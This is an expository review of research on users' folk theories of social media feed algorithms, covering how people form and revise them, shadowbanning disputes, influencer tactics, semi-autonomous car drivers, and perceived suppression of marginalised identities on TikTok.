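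*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports similar beliefs among young adults about the news in their feeds. The most satisfied participants felt in control, and one said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Dissatisfied participants thought the algorithm had an agenda unrelated to their preferences. Another participant's remark that users "are no longer themselves; they're literally their news feed" combines the representative and influential theories.

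It isn't clear whether feeling in control makes people satisfied or satisfied people take credit for a feed they like. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* mentions an earlier experiment that gives some evidence for the first explanation. People given placebo controls, which did nothing, were more satisfied with their news feed. So believing the controllable theory may make people happier with a feed even when the theory is false.

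### Mechanisms, motives and judgments

The lists mix beliefs about how the system works, what the company wants, and what the system is like for people or does to them. A few entries in the following table could go in more than one column.

| List | How it works | What the company wants | What it is like for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook laboratory study | All except Eye of Providence | – | Eye of Providence |
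| #RIPTwitter | Opposition, comparison, popularity, relevance | Platform-directed | Generic |
| Norwegian survey | – | Exploitative | Confining, practical, reductive, intangible |
| German interviews and survey | Personal interaction, popularity, categorization, algorithmic thinking | Economic orientation | – |
| Additions from Instagram | Controllable | – | Representative, influential |

Nearly all the Facebook theories are about how the feed works, while most of the Norwegian ones are judgments. The Facebook participants were trying to explain the difference between two columns of posts, whereas the Norwegians were asked about good and bad consequences, so the contrast doesn't show that Americans and Norwegians think about feeds differently.

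One person can hold beliefs from every column. A woman who believes that her feed gives her more of whatever she clicks on has good reason to call it confining, and she may also think Facebook designed it that way to sell advertisements. Gagrčin and colleagues say that research on how people understand algorithms lacks a cohesive framework. Adding up the lists would exaggerate the number of theories because some of them overlap. Popularity is on the Facebook, Twitter and German lists, and the personal interaction theory on the German list looks much like the personal engagement theory on the Facebook list. Researchers found these two beliefs with different methods and in more than one country, so we can be more confident that they are common than that, say, the fresh blood theory is.

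The kind of belief also determines what evidence would count against it. If someone thinks text posts reach more people than videos, a researcher with enough posts, or an engineer at Facebook, could check. Testing a belief about motive requires evidence about the people who run the company. The order of the feed is weak evidence of motive, since the company may not have intended it. Two people who agree about the mechanism and the motive can still disagree about whether the feed is confining, if one of them likes to see only football.

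Learning how an algorithm works doesn't necessarily change what people think of its decisions, either. In *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, Eslamimehdiabadi (2019) told people more about how an algorithm filtered reviews. They understood its decisions better but were no more or less likely to agree with them.

### Where the theories come from

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students at one American university. Twelve talked about Facebook, ten about Instagram and six about Twitter. The interviewers asked about past posts, especially ones that had gone badly or had surprising results, and listed everything the participant thought might affect who saw a post. They wrote each factor on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to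 show how the platform worked. They then added cards for factors from earlier studies, such as location and celebrity status, and asked for a second arrangement.

Most participants (89%) drew on what they had seen on the platform itself. One had noticed that their Instagram Explore page showed only weightlifting videos, while their brother's showed cats, which he liked, and professional wrestling, apparently because he had once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it. Others reasoned from what was missing. An exchange student with most of their friends in Singapore decided that location didn't matter on Instagram, because posts by friends in the United States didn't come first. Another participant had seen a button on Facebook for hiding similar content and concluded that a post's content must be an important factor in the ranking.

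These inferences are reasonable but weak. The exchange student may have interacted much more with the friends in Singapore, which could easily hide a small effect of location. The button shows that Facebook wants to know what people dislike, but not how much weight Facebook gives the answer.

A weak inference can still be useful. A student from India wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America, but the photos got little attention. While searching Instagram for a football tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, and started adding them to posts. More people responded, including those friends. The student now believes that hashtags are the main factor in how far a post spreads. This may be wrong, since hashtags could have helped just by making the photos easier to find in searches, however the feed algorithm treats them, but using hashtags was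 good advice either way.

Half the participants combined their own observations with information from outside the platform, mostly from friends, partners and the press. One had noticed in high school that strangers' posts showed up when a friend had commented on them. Years later, the participant's boyfriend, who had read a post about it on Reddit, said that Facebook filtered posts by how often people liked each other's posts, and the participant took this as confirmation. This confirmation is weaker than it seems if the Reddit poster was also guessing from a feed.

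People also fill gaps with assumptions about what the company wants. One participant reasoned that Instagram makes money from celebrities and influencers, so it would put their posts at the top. This belief about mechanism came from a belief about motive, which is one reason the columns in the table are hard to separate.

DeVito and colleagues report that participants who relied only on information from the platform all had above-average internet skills, and that those who relied only on outside information all had below-average skills. People who find a website hard to read plausibly depend more on advice. But if 25 of the 28 participants used information from the platform, at most three relied on outside information alone, so the evidence about that group is anecdotal.

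Teenagers seem to learn in similar ways. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* describes adolescents who worked out by trial and error how their behaviour affected their recommendations. Some understood more because of lessons at school, relatives who knew about technology, or experience of making content. Schellewald (2022), in *Theorizing stories about algorithms*, emphasises conversation. He argues that the stories TikTok users tell about algorithms prompt people to think about algorithms again, and that ideas about an invisible system form and survive this way.

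The news can spread theories quickly. Before the BuzzFeed article, Twitter users had no relevance-ranked timeline to think about. Within five days, thousands had published their views on what it would do, and many of these views came directly from their beliefs about Facebook.

A message that began to circulate in late 2017 claimed that Facebook's "new algorithm" showed people posts from only 25 or 26 friends. It asked readers to leave a comment, which would "bypass the system", and then to copy the message into their own post. The *Washington Post* debunked the claim, but people were still sharing the message when Facebook denied it in *No, Your News Feed Is Not Limited to Posts From 26 Friends* (2019). The advice to comment may have helped the rumour survive. Someone who comments on a friend's post gives Facebook evidence of interest in that friend, and may well see more of the friend's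 posts afterwards. This would look like proof that the trick had worked, although the comment would have the same effect without any limit of 26 friends.

The interviews with the 28 young people don't show how much weight users give to official explanations. One participant had learned about Facebook partly from its help pages, but DeVito and colleagues group help manuals with friends and magazines as outside information, even though the platform writes the manuals. A user who suspects the company of hiding things also has reason to discount what it publishes about its algorithm.

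Most participants were ready to revise their theories. DeVito and colleagues classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10% to 20% of how Facebook's feed works, used three times as many factors in the second arrangement as in the first. Another rejected every extra card and trusted only personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from the platform itself, with little input from others. DeVito (2021) examines how people also revise their theories when a platform changes.

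### Do people hold these theories before anyone asks?

Most of this evidence comes from people who were answering questions, and they may have made up their theories on the spot. Suppose a man has never wondered how his feed works. An interviewer shows him that a friend's posts are missing and asks why. He wants to be helpful, so he comes up with an explanation during the interview, and the researcher records it as a folk theory.

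Some of the Facebook theories look very much like this. Quartz illustrates the fresh blood theory with a participant explaining why a friend was in the "mostly shown" column, which existed only in FeedVis. The person with the randomness theory began with "I'm guessing".

The tweets also support this. DeVito and colleagues found no theories in them as detailed as those people gave in earlier interviews. The researchers suggest that interviews may bring out a causal theory that people work out when they think about the question, while tweets may show an implicit "theory in use" that people have all the time.

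As a precaution, the interviewers in the later study told participants that there were no wrong answers and that they themselves didn't know how the platform really worked. This takes away the pressure to find the right answer, but it doesn't discourage guessing and may even encourage it. The extra cards are a bigger problem. When someone triples the number of factors after the researchers hand them cards listing factors, the second arrangement partly reflects what the researchers supplied.

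Even so, the objection can't explain everything, because people also state theories when no researcher is around, as the rumour about 26 friends shows. According to a conference report on snurb.info, another researcher collected 179 prominent YouTube videos that claimed to explain YouTube's algorithm, and found eight folk theories in them. The people who make such videos have thought about the algorithm far more than most viewers have, so the videos don't show what an ordinary user believes, but they do spread detailed theories. The tweets probably understate what people believe, because they were very short and were about a feature that nobody had used yet.

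People had also acted on some of the theories before being interviewed, so the interviewers can't have created those beliefs. The participant who liked posts and then hid them described a habit, and the student from India had started posting differently because of the hashtag theory. Researchers usually have only the participant's word for such habits, but it is easier to remember what one does than to explain how an algorithm works.

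Surveys also give some reason to doubt that people make up their theories on the spot. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, to find the theories behind the metaphors in a sample of 1,547 people, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597. If every respondent had made up something different, the second analysis would have had little to replicate.

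This shows that people's answers follow stable patterns, but it doesn't show that they held these beliefs before they were asked. Thousands of people might invent similar answers because they have used the same website and heard similar things about technology. The German survey has the same limitation. A respondent who reads that popular posts reach more people may agree because it sounds right, without having thought about it before.

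One could also accept that people make up theories in interviews but deny that this matters much, since they do the same in ordinary life. A woman who notices that she hasn't seen a friend's posts for weeks wonders why, and answers from what she can see and what she has heard, much as she would in an interview. *Making Sense of Algorithm* (2025) argues that users' ideas about algorithms are the fullest understanding they can form from their experience, and that it is wrong to call these ideas misconceptions. On this view, an interview shows how a person would explain the feed if something prompted her to think about it.

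This finding is useful, but it shows less than many summaries of the research suggest, because a theory that people form in an interview won't guide what they do if they forget it afterwards. Researchers can test for this by asking again months later. When Kempton did so with Bill, Bill no longer held the thermostat theory he had worked out in the interview.

The objection therefore weakens some findings much more than others. Of the ten Facebook theories, personal engagement and the control panel seem most likely to be beliefs people already held, since users described habits that depended on them. Global popularity is probably one too, because people wrote about it on Twitter without being asked. The fresh blood and randomness theories may be little more than good answers to an unexpected question, and so may a ranking of a dozen factors that someone made by arranging cards for an interviewer.

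## How theories guide use, and how use revises them

People act on their theories about their feeds and take the results as evidence. Someone who believes that liking posts brings more of the same will like a friend's photos, watch for more of them, and keep or change the theory depending on what appears. People learn to steer their feeds this way, but they can also pick up many false beliefs.

### Training a feed

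Some users think of a recommender as something they can train. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports that Siles and colleagues found this theory among Spotify users, along with a second one in which the algorithm is a kind of social being that watches the user.

Anna, an invented user, is tired of diet videos. She believes that her video app records how long she watches, so she swipes every diet video away within a second or two and lets every baking video play to the end. Diet videos fall from 12 of every 100 in her feed the week before to 7 the week after, and Anna concludes that training the app this way works.

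Her theory is plausible, since viewing time is one of the signals that platforms commonly use. But the drop is weak evidence for it, because several other things could have caused it:

- She changed two habits at once. The extra baking videos may have pushed out diet videos even if the app ignores skips.
- January ended, and fewer people were posting about diets.
- The company changed its ranking that week.
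- It was luck. If nothing had changed and each video were an independent draw, a drop of five or more would still happen about one time in seven.

Anna could tell these apart only if she had a second account with the same history on which she kept watching as before, and nobody has one. She also can't see what the app recorded. If she stares at a diet video for ten seconds because it annoys her, the app may count that as interest.

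People don't necessarily correct a theory after bad results either. If the diet videos keep coming, Anna can decide that the app needs more time, or that it also counts what her friends watch. In Popowski and colleagues' prediction experiment, participants learned during practice rounds whether they had guessed the algorithm's ranking correctly, and more than 50 described adding factors to their theory after some wrong guesses. One began with the time of posting, then added replies, retweets and likes, and thought political content might matter too. People with such lists rarely explained how the factors combined. Such a theory is hard to refute because some combination of the factors will fit almost any feed.

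DeVito's *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (2021) describes one of the most careful tests by an ordinary user. A participant suspected that Facebook gives a "love" reaction more weight than a "like". The participant and nine friends picked five people, five pages and five groups that they all followed. Three of the ten only liked posts from these sources, three only loved them, three reacted as they normally would, and one didn't react at all. They charted what came up in their feeds and found that loving posts brought in more from the same sources. This test is far better than Anna's because it has comparison groups. But each group had at most three people, each with their own history on Facebook, so one unusual feed could produce the whole difference.

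### What people do with their theories

Most people make smaller changes to how they use a platform, such as liking a post and then hiding it. One of DeVito's participants believed that Facebook had begun to favour the friends a user interacts with most. The participant objected to this, so they searched for neglected friends and liked many of their old posts. Another, who thought influencers had taken over the feed, changed their own network of contacts to show the platform that they were a different sort of person. A third, who posted about education and activism, asked readers to comment because comments seemed to have become more important.

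The stakes are higher for people who want to make money from being seen. *Playing the visibility game* (Cotter, 2019) followed discussions among aspiring and established Instagram influencers, mainly in closed Facebook groups, from September 2017 to January 2018. Their followings ranged from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. They considered finding out how the algorithm worked part of their job and called it "research". Many ran what they called A/B tests, trying two strategies and comparing the results. Technology companies run these tests by randomly assigning thousands of users to two versions at the same time. An influencer who posts at noon on Monday and in the evening on Tuesday has changed the hour, the day and the post, so she can't tell which of them affected the results. Some influencers had doubts, and one asked whether anybody in the group actually worked for Instagram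 or whether people were just repeating what they had heard.

The influencers mostly agreed on the main rule, which one of them put as "engagement comes from engagement". By this rule, posts with many likes and comments reach more people, who then add more. The influencers disagreed about how to get the first likes and comments. One camp believed that Instagram's algorithms could recognise real relationships, so its members answered comments, left thoughtful ones on other people's posts and tried to make original content. The other camp believed that looking popular was enough. Some of its members joined "pods", private groups that like and comment on each other's new posts. Some pods set a minimum number of words for a comment so that it would look real to the algorithm. Others in this camp followed strangers in the hope of being followed back, then unfollowed those who didn't.

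Cotter traces the split to older ideas about what an influencer should be, authentic or enterprising, and concludes that algorithms shape what people do without fully determining it. The split also involves a factual question, whether Instagram's software could tell a pod from a group of real fans. Neither camp could settle this from its own results, because an influencer who chats with followers will probably gain more of them even if the software can't tell sincere comments from fake ones. Cotter studied what influencers wrote to each other rather than what happened to their accounts, so her study can't show which camp did better.

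Other creators can supply some of the comparisons that a single user lacks. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) spent three years following British beauty vloggers and interviewed ten beauty and lifestyle vloggers. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and tactics that creators share to stay visible and keep their income steady. A vlogger called Astrid said that when her videos did badly, she and her friends would ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" If they all are, YouTube may have changed something, but if only Astrid is, the problem is probably her videos.

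Around the start of 2018, many vloggers suspected that YouTube no longer showed subscribers every new video from the channels they followed. One ran an Instagram poll asking whether her latest video had appeared in people's subscription boxes. Another asked her Twitter followers for pictures of their subscription boxes and got 41 images, many of them irrelevant. Such answers come from the most devoted fans, whose feeds may be unusual, but they are still data about something YouTube hadn't confirmed.

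Gossip also spreads theories with much less evidence behind them. One vlogger assured another on Twitter, where both women's followers could read it, that there was something in a YouTube playbook about the algorithm rewarding 15 minutes of video a week. A popular vlogger told Bishop that she had started with beauty videos because she had heard that they did well. Astrid, who mostly talks about books, sometimes makes a video about what is in her bag, and says that such videos get five times as many views. She may be right about the views, but the cause could be that more people want to watch these videos, rather than that the algorithm favors them. Either way, Astrid should make them, which is close to YouTube's official advice to make videos that the audience likes.

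People also sell these theories. The non-profit Internet Creators Guild offered members a log of unconfirmed changes to platforms for $75 to $500 a year. Bishop (2020), in *Algorithmic experts*, describes people who have built careers selling advice about the algorithm to other YouTubers. They have a commercial reason to make the algorithm seem important, since creators who blame their videos for poor results don't need an algorithm expert. Cotter, in *Platform Epistemology*, writes that influencers also learn from contacts inside Instagram, and that what the company chooses to disclose affects which claims they regard as legitimate.

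### Shadowbanning

The company's statements were especially influential in the dispute over shadowbanning. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* explains that people now use the term for the many ways a platform may remove their posts or make them less visible without telling them. Some influencers in Cotter's first study said that Instagram had shadowbanned them after they left too many likes or comments in a short time. Others thought that these influencers' posts were just doing badly. Even so, people feared being shadowbanned and commonly varied their hashtags from post to post as a precaution.

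In 2020 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (Cotter, 2023) uses the dispute over shadowbanning to develop the idea of "black box gaslighting". Because users assume that a company knows its own algorithm best, the company can make them doubt what they have learned for themselves and make well-founded criticism look unreliable. *Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022) describes a repeating cycle in which users accuse a platform of hiding their posts, the platform issues a vaguely worded denial, users complain of gaslighting, and the platform publishes something more conciliatory.

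Users and platforms disagree partly because they define "shadowbanning" differently. According to Inforrm (2022), a blog about media law, platforms usually base their denials on the word's 2001 meaning, when forums hid a person's posts from everyone else. They have blamed individual complaints on glitches, dull content or chance. Yet most admit to reducing the visibility of some posts. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, writes that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged this most clearly. They call it their policy on "borderline content", meaning material that comes close to breaking the rules. In 2019, a year before Mosseri's denial, Instagram had begun to demote posts it considered inappropriate.

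The users were right that platforms quietly demote posts. A denial that is true only of the 2001 meaning would mislead anyone who trusted it and used the word in the newer sense, whatever the companies intended. This supports Cotter's argument about authority, but it doesn't show that the companies meant to make users doubt themselves, which is what "gaslighting" suggests in everyday speech.

Even if a platform does shadowban some accounts, most people who blame a shadowban for a bad month may be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform demotes 100 of every 10,000 accounts, that all 100 have a bad month as a result, and that one in five of the others has a bad month anyway. Then 2,080 accounts have a bad month, and only about one in twenty of them was demoted.

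Hidden demotion also makes it harder for users to learn from experience. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that users can't change their behaviour to avoid a penalty if they don't know that the platform objects to it. It draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a right to an explanation from those with power over them, so that they can follow the rules and challenge mistakes. Without an explanation, an influencer may spend months changing hashtags when the platform objected to the photos.

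### When a theory stops working

Platforms change constantly, so even a good theory can go out of date. DeVito studied how people cope with this by following 25 LGBTQ+ users in the United States for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. She chose them because they often have to think hard about who will see a post, and she excluded professional influencers. Each week they did a task, such as drawing how a post gets from them to the people who see it, listing changes they had noticed over four years, or writing to the head of a platform. DeVito then interviewed each of them for about 75 minutes.

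She sorted their thinking into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the person believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Some system is at work | "Internet magic" gets posts to friends |
| Causal powers | The system has a particular effect | It picks which posts friends see |
| Mechanistic fragments | Several factors count | Likes, time of posting and closeness all matter |
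| Mechanistic ordering | The factors fit together in a certain way | It keeps only close friends' posts, then ranks them mainly by past comments |

Before replacing a theory, people have to notice that something has changed. All but three of the participants had noticed some change in an algorithm, though they usually described the change without mentioning an algorithm. For example, one participant had realised that the "In case you missed it" feature meant people might now see a tweet at the top of their timeline long after it was posted. Participants also tended to mistake changes in ranking for changes to buttons and menus, which are easier to see.

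People with more detailed theories found it easier to adapt because they could adjust parts of them, which someone who attributes everything to internet magic cannot do. The participant who changed their network of contacts already believed that several things affected the feed, including how similar two users are. When influencers' posts began to crowd the feed, this person decided that fame had become more important and acted on the idea about similarity. People at the two lower levels mostly watched and waited, tried the new options for an hour or so, checked their privacy settings or posted less. Those at the two upper levels asked more people, read more and experimented more.

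Adapting also took motivation. Participants saw it as work, and their willingness to do it depended on what DeVito calls "platform spirit", a user's idea of what the platform is and what it is for. One participant had used Tumblr to explore sexuality and left when the site banned pornography and nudity. Another called Tumblr "disorganized at best" but put up with it because it still felt like a safe place to say personal things. When a change went against their idea of the platform, most people left or cut back. Only some participants with both detailed theories and a strong attachment to the platform stayed and fought back, including the person who liked old posts.

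DeVito concludes that teaching people to think about mechanisms would help them cope with change. This is plausible, but her study can't establish it. People who care about a platform probably spend more time working out how it functions, so their persistence may explain both their detailed theories and their success in adapting. Nor did she distinguish real changes from ones that participants only believed had happened. She considers this distinction unimportant for understanding how users react, but it matters a great deal for judging whether they adapted well. Effort spent adjusting to an imaginary change is wasted, and although a detailed theory gives people more things to try, all of them may be wrong.

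### Theories behind the wheel

If Anna's theory is wrong, she sees a few more diet videos. The stakes are higher for drivers of semi-autonomous cars, who have to act on their theories about an algorithm at 75 miles an hour. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American owners of such cars, which can steer and control their own speed but need a driver ready to take over. Twelve drove Teslas.

Their theories were mostly about what the car can "see". One driver thought it became overwhelmed in busy streets because it sensed everything at once. Another, after long stretches in Montana and North Dakota without another car in sight, thought it stopped working when it had too little input. A third said it tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. The first two theories give opposite explanations, though both could be partly true. These theories helped drivers decide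 where to take over, and a theory can be useful for this even when it is wrong. For example, a driver who doesn't trust the car on hills is ready to act at the next one, whatever makes the car stop.

Whether drivers overestimate or underestimate their car matters more than by how much. One driver's car had swerved to avoid a deer, but had also driven straight through large boxes and potholes. A driver who had seen only the swerve and concluded that the car avoids anything large might not react to a box in time. A driver who believes that the car avoids nothing except traffic cones, as one participant nearly did, will take over too often but lose very little. Perry and Ammari don't report that a wrong theory injured anyone, so the danger is an inference from cases like these.

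Drivers could see the car respond at once, but they still couldn't tell why it acted as it did. Several described "phantom braking", when the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One guessed that the camera had mistaken something for a hole, and another, whose car braked suddenly on the freeway, blamed the shadows of overpasses. Only one of the Tesla owners could share her car's data logs with the researchers, thanks to California's privacy law, and she had never looked at them before. Another driver pressed a button to send the engineers a recording whenever his car jerked at the gravel road to his house. After an update the car did better there, and he credited his recordings, which may be right, though his evidence is no better than Anna's.

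Perry and Ammari say that none of the drivers knew whether others had the same problems. This seems too strong, since one driver had read that the autopilot switched off just before accidents "for a lot of people". But the drivers had nothing as useful as Astrid's chats with other vloggers, and they couldn't safely experiment instead, as a vlogger can by posting a bad video to see what happens. A driver who trusts the car at a certain bend gets the same reassuring result every day until the car fails there.

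The sample was small and mostly male, and the study relied on drivers' memories. Ten of the drivers used a test version of Tesla's software, so the particular faults may be out of date, but the causes of such faults are probably still hard to find.

### Predicting without understanding

Astrid's handbag videos and the hill that stopped the car suggest that a theory can be useful without being right. Popowski and colleagues' experiment makes it possible to measure how often this happens, because the researchers knew exactly how each of their 25 algorithms worked. Their theory is that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

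- **Available:** the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes passes, while ranking by the proportion of commas in the punctuation fails.
- **Compact:** people can treat it as a single idea. Likes minus twenty times retweets, all divided by views, fails.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm judge posts in much the same way. Likes with random errors added to the counts fail.

The five algorithms that met all three conditions ranked posts by likes, date, toxicity, writing quality and how factual they sounded. People predicted these correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other twenty. Guessing would give 50%. People predicted the hardest of the five correctly 79.6% of the time, and the easiest of the others 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference.

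Some of this is close to true by definition. Someone who has thought of the right idea and judges posts as the algorithm does will almost certainly predict it correctly. The researchers also decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the failures were contrived. The more informative result is that a program's simplicity did little to help people understand it. For example, hardly anyone guessed that one program was counting commas.

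When people couldn't find the rule, they guessed from what they could see. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement counts such as likes and views, 44% still believed that it used them. This casts some doubt on the popularity and engagement theories that recur in studies of real feeds. Those theories may well be roughly right about Facebook, but people would probably hold them even if they were wrong, because the counts appear under every post.

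Only 133 of the 1,250 participants worked out the rule completely or almost completely. But 8% of all participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was trying to predict used likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted words like "I" and "my", scored almost perfectly by ranking posts of a certain age lower. In the researchers' set of posts, the features these participants relied on happened to go together with the ones the algorithms used. Such luck was unusual, and people with completely wrong theories were right 55% of the time on average.

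These successes depend on correlation, which is enough for predicting a ranking but not for changing it. In the experiment, ranking posts by retweets gave the same order as ranking them by likes in every pair the researchers compared, so a participant who believed that only retweets mattered would have predicted the likes algorithm perfectly. But if that person asked friends to retweet a post without liking it, the post wouldn't move. The experiment tested only prediction, and Popowski and colleagues suggest that later studies test whether people can change a post to get it ranked higher.

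How accurate a theory needs to be therefore depends on what someone uses it for. To predict what a feed will show, people need only a pattern that continues to hold. To steer the feed, they need to know at least one thing that affects it, but they can be wrong about the rest. People who think a thermostat works like a valve, for example, can still use it to get warm. A driver has to be right about when the car fails, but can be quite wrong about why. Even a false theory may be enough for someone who only wants to feel in control.

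### What this means for transparency

If people can predict an algorithm only when they can keep its basic idea in mind, publishing more detail won't necessarily help. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at predicting it. They think users of commercial feeds already know that likes and comments matter but don't know how a platform combines them. Platforms could show each post's score, or explain how they weight these signals more precisely than they do now. The researchers admit that companies may refuse, because creators would use the information to raise their posts' ranking.

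They also suggest designing feeds around ideas that people recognise, such as putting well-written posts first, even if measuring those ideas takes a very complex model. This is promising, but the experiment's feeds were not personalised and showed only political posts, ranked by an algorithm that never changed. Real platforms also want to sell advertisements, limit abuse and suit each user's taste, and each added aim makes the ranking less like a single idea.

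Users with different theories also want different kinds of explanation. In DeVito's study, people with simple theories asked for shorter explanations in plain language. Those with detailed theories were happy with complicated information if they could search it, and they wanted to know why the platform had made a change.

A general explanation of an algorithm may be of little use to someone with a lot at stake. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. Someone who is casually browsing may only need to know that popular posts come first and inappropriate ones go further down. The person posting about self-harm needs to know exactly what the platform counts as inappropriate and, if a post disappears from other people's feeds, whether that was the reason.

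## How theories differ between groups

People may explain a feed differently depending on how much they have at stake in it. Someone who posts about recovering from self-harm, for example, has more at stake than someone who only browses. Researchers have looked for such differences by interviewing particular groups, such as Black TikTok users, well-off Indians and Spotify listeners in Costa Rica. Most of these studies cover only one small group, so they can show that a theory exists in that group but not that it is more common there than elsewhere.

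Showing that two groups hold different theories requires asking enough people in each group the same question. Suppose that 12 of 15 gay users (80%) and 9 of 15 straight users (60%) tell an interviewer that TikTok hides gay people's videos. If gay and straight users in general were equally likely to believe this, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about two in five such studies.

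### The identity strainer

Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users about the For You page, the app's main feed, for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021). Participants believed that the algorithm actively suppresses content tied to certain social identities. They mentioned race and ethnicity, body size and looks, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and membership of political and social justice groups. Karizat and colleagues call this the identity strainer theory, since the algorithm supposedly lets some people's videos through and catches others'. They use the term "algorithmic privilege" for the advantage held by people whose identities help their videos through.

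The theory does not specify a motive, and each possible one calls for a different remedy. A believer might think that TikTok's managers dislike fat people, that the managers expect advertisers to dislike them, or that the software has learned viewers' prejudices.

Acting on this theory, some participants changed what they did on the app so that their feed would match their sense of who they were. Participants also resisted the suppression, alone or with others, and changed how they presented themselves. Anna, the invented user who swiped away diet videos, wanted only to improve her own feed, but someone with the strainer theory also has a reason to like a disabled creator's video that she doesn't much enjoy, because the like may help it reach strangers.

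A group can also be visible and still feel misrepresented. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* extends the strainer theory to Black femme creators and argues that the platform places them in "controlling narratives". The idea comes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose "controlling images" are stereotypes that help to justify the oppression of Black women. In this version of the theory, the platform filters out whatever doesn't fit the stereotype. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. They had built feeds that affirmed their identity, but stereotypes and violent videos kept appearing in them.

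Members of one group also differ among themselves, so a single summary of the group's views describes them poorly. Parfaite (2024), in *'Filtered Out' But Not Forgotten*, surveyed Black TikTok users and found that those who considered race central to their identity tended to see the algorithm as both responsive and insensitive. Both can be true, since a feed can be full of Black creators and still show them mostly in videos about racism.

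### Theories about removed posts

For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023), Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, sexual and gender minorities about moderation, the removal or hiding of posts that a platform considers against its rules. One participant, a transgender man, had posted photos of his chest after surgery, and Facebook removed them as nudity, although its rules allow such photos. He concluded that the software couldn't tell them from other topless pictures, and he accepted that people couldn't check every post by hand.

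This theory is good because it explains why a post that follows the rules disappears, without assuming that anyone at Facebook dislikes transgender people. Another participant had weaker evidence. They suspected Facebook was hiding their posts about trans politics, so they asked friends to like the posts. Few did, and the participant vaguely blamed suppression, but the friends may just have ignored the request.

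Participants' most common response was to avoid words for their identity or replace them with coded words that the software might miss. Some used the platforms less or left. Participants generally trusted their own theories more than the published rules, which many found unclear. One saw no point in reading Instagram's rules because "they're just gonna update them anyways".

Mayworm and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Content removals gave people a worse impression of a platform's purpose, people used that impression to explain how moderation worked, and the explanation made the impression worse. Users may then mistake a dull post that nobody liked for further evidence of their explanation.

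One study recruited only people from minorities who had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disputed. All 24 participants thought that platforms were biased against marginalised users, but with that sample the study was very unlikely to find anything else. A white, straight man who has lost a post may be just as sure that the platform is biased against people like him.

### How much of the strainer theory is true

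Independent evidence supports part of this theory. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) recounts that in 2019 the German site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people. In 2020, *The Intercept* reported that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by "ugly" and poor people. So the users who listed disability, looks and class were right that TikTok had suppressed posts on these grounds. They may have known this from the news, since both reports came out before Karizat and colleagues' study.

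The participants were less accurate about the means. The leaked documents concern human moderators, whereas in the strainer theory an algorithm is responsible. Ungless and colleagues point out that TikTok users often use "the algorithm" to mean both the ranking and the moderation. In that broad sense, the participants were close to the truth.

The evidence on race and sexuality is more indirect. In a 2021 survey of users of several platforms by Haimson and colleagues, Black, transgender and conservative users all reported many content removals. The conservatives had typically lost posts that broke rules on hate speech or misinformation, while Black and transgender users had lost posts about their own lives that followed the rules. A biased system would produce this pattern, but the survey relied on users' own descriptions of what was removed.

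Marc Faddoul, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tried TikTok's account suggestions in 2020. According to Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge*, the app tended to suggest people who matched the accounts he already followed in race, age or facial features. This pattern can arise without software that looks at faces, because people who follow one young blonde dancer may well follow others. If most viewers start with white creators, such suggestions could keep them from seeing Black creators, even if no one suppresses those creators in the ordinary sense by lowering their scores.

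A recommender can also hold a group back because of how viewers behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app shows each new video to a few hundred people and then shows it more widely only if at least 40% watch to the end. A cookery video that 44% would finish passes the test. But if the cook is in a wheelchair and one viewer in ten swipes away on seeing it, the share falls to 39.6% and the video stops there. Although nine viewers in ten behaved decently, the cook has lost nearly her whole audience. If her theory is that the app hides disabled people on purpose, she is right about the effect, but nobody at the company chose it.

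### A survey with a comparison group

Ungless and colleagues ran one of the few studies that asked marginalised and other users the same questions. They surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said TikTok had removed something they had posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed something.

| Ethnic group | Number | Reported a removal | Suspected suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
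| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

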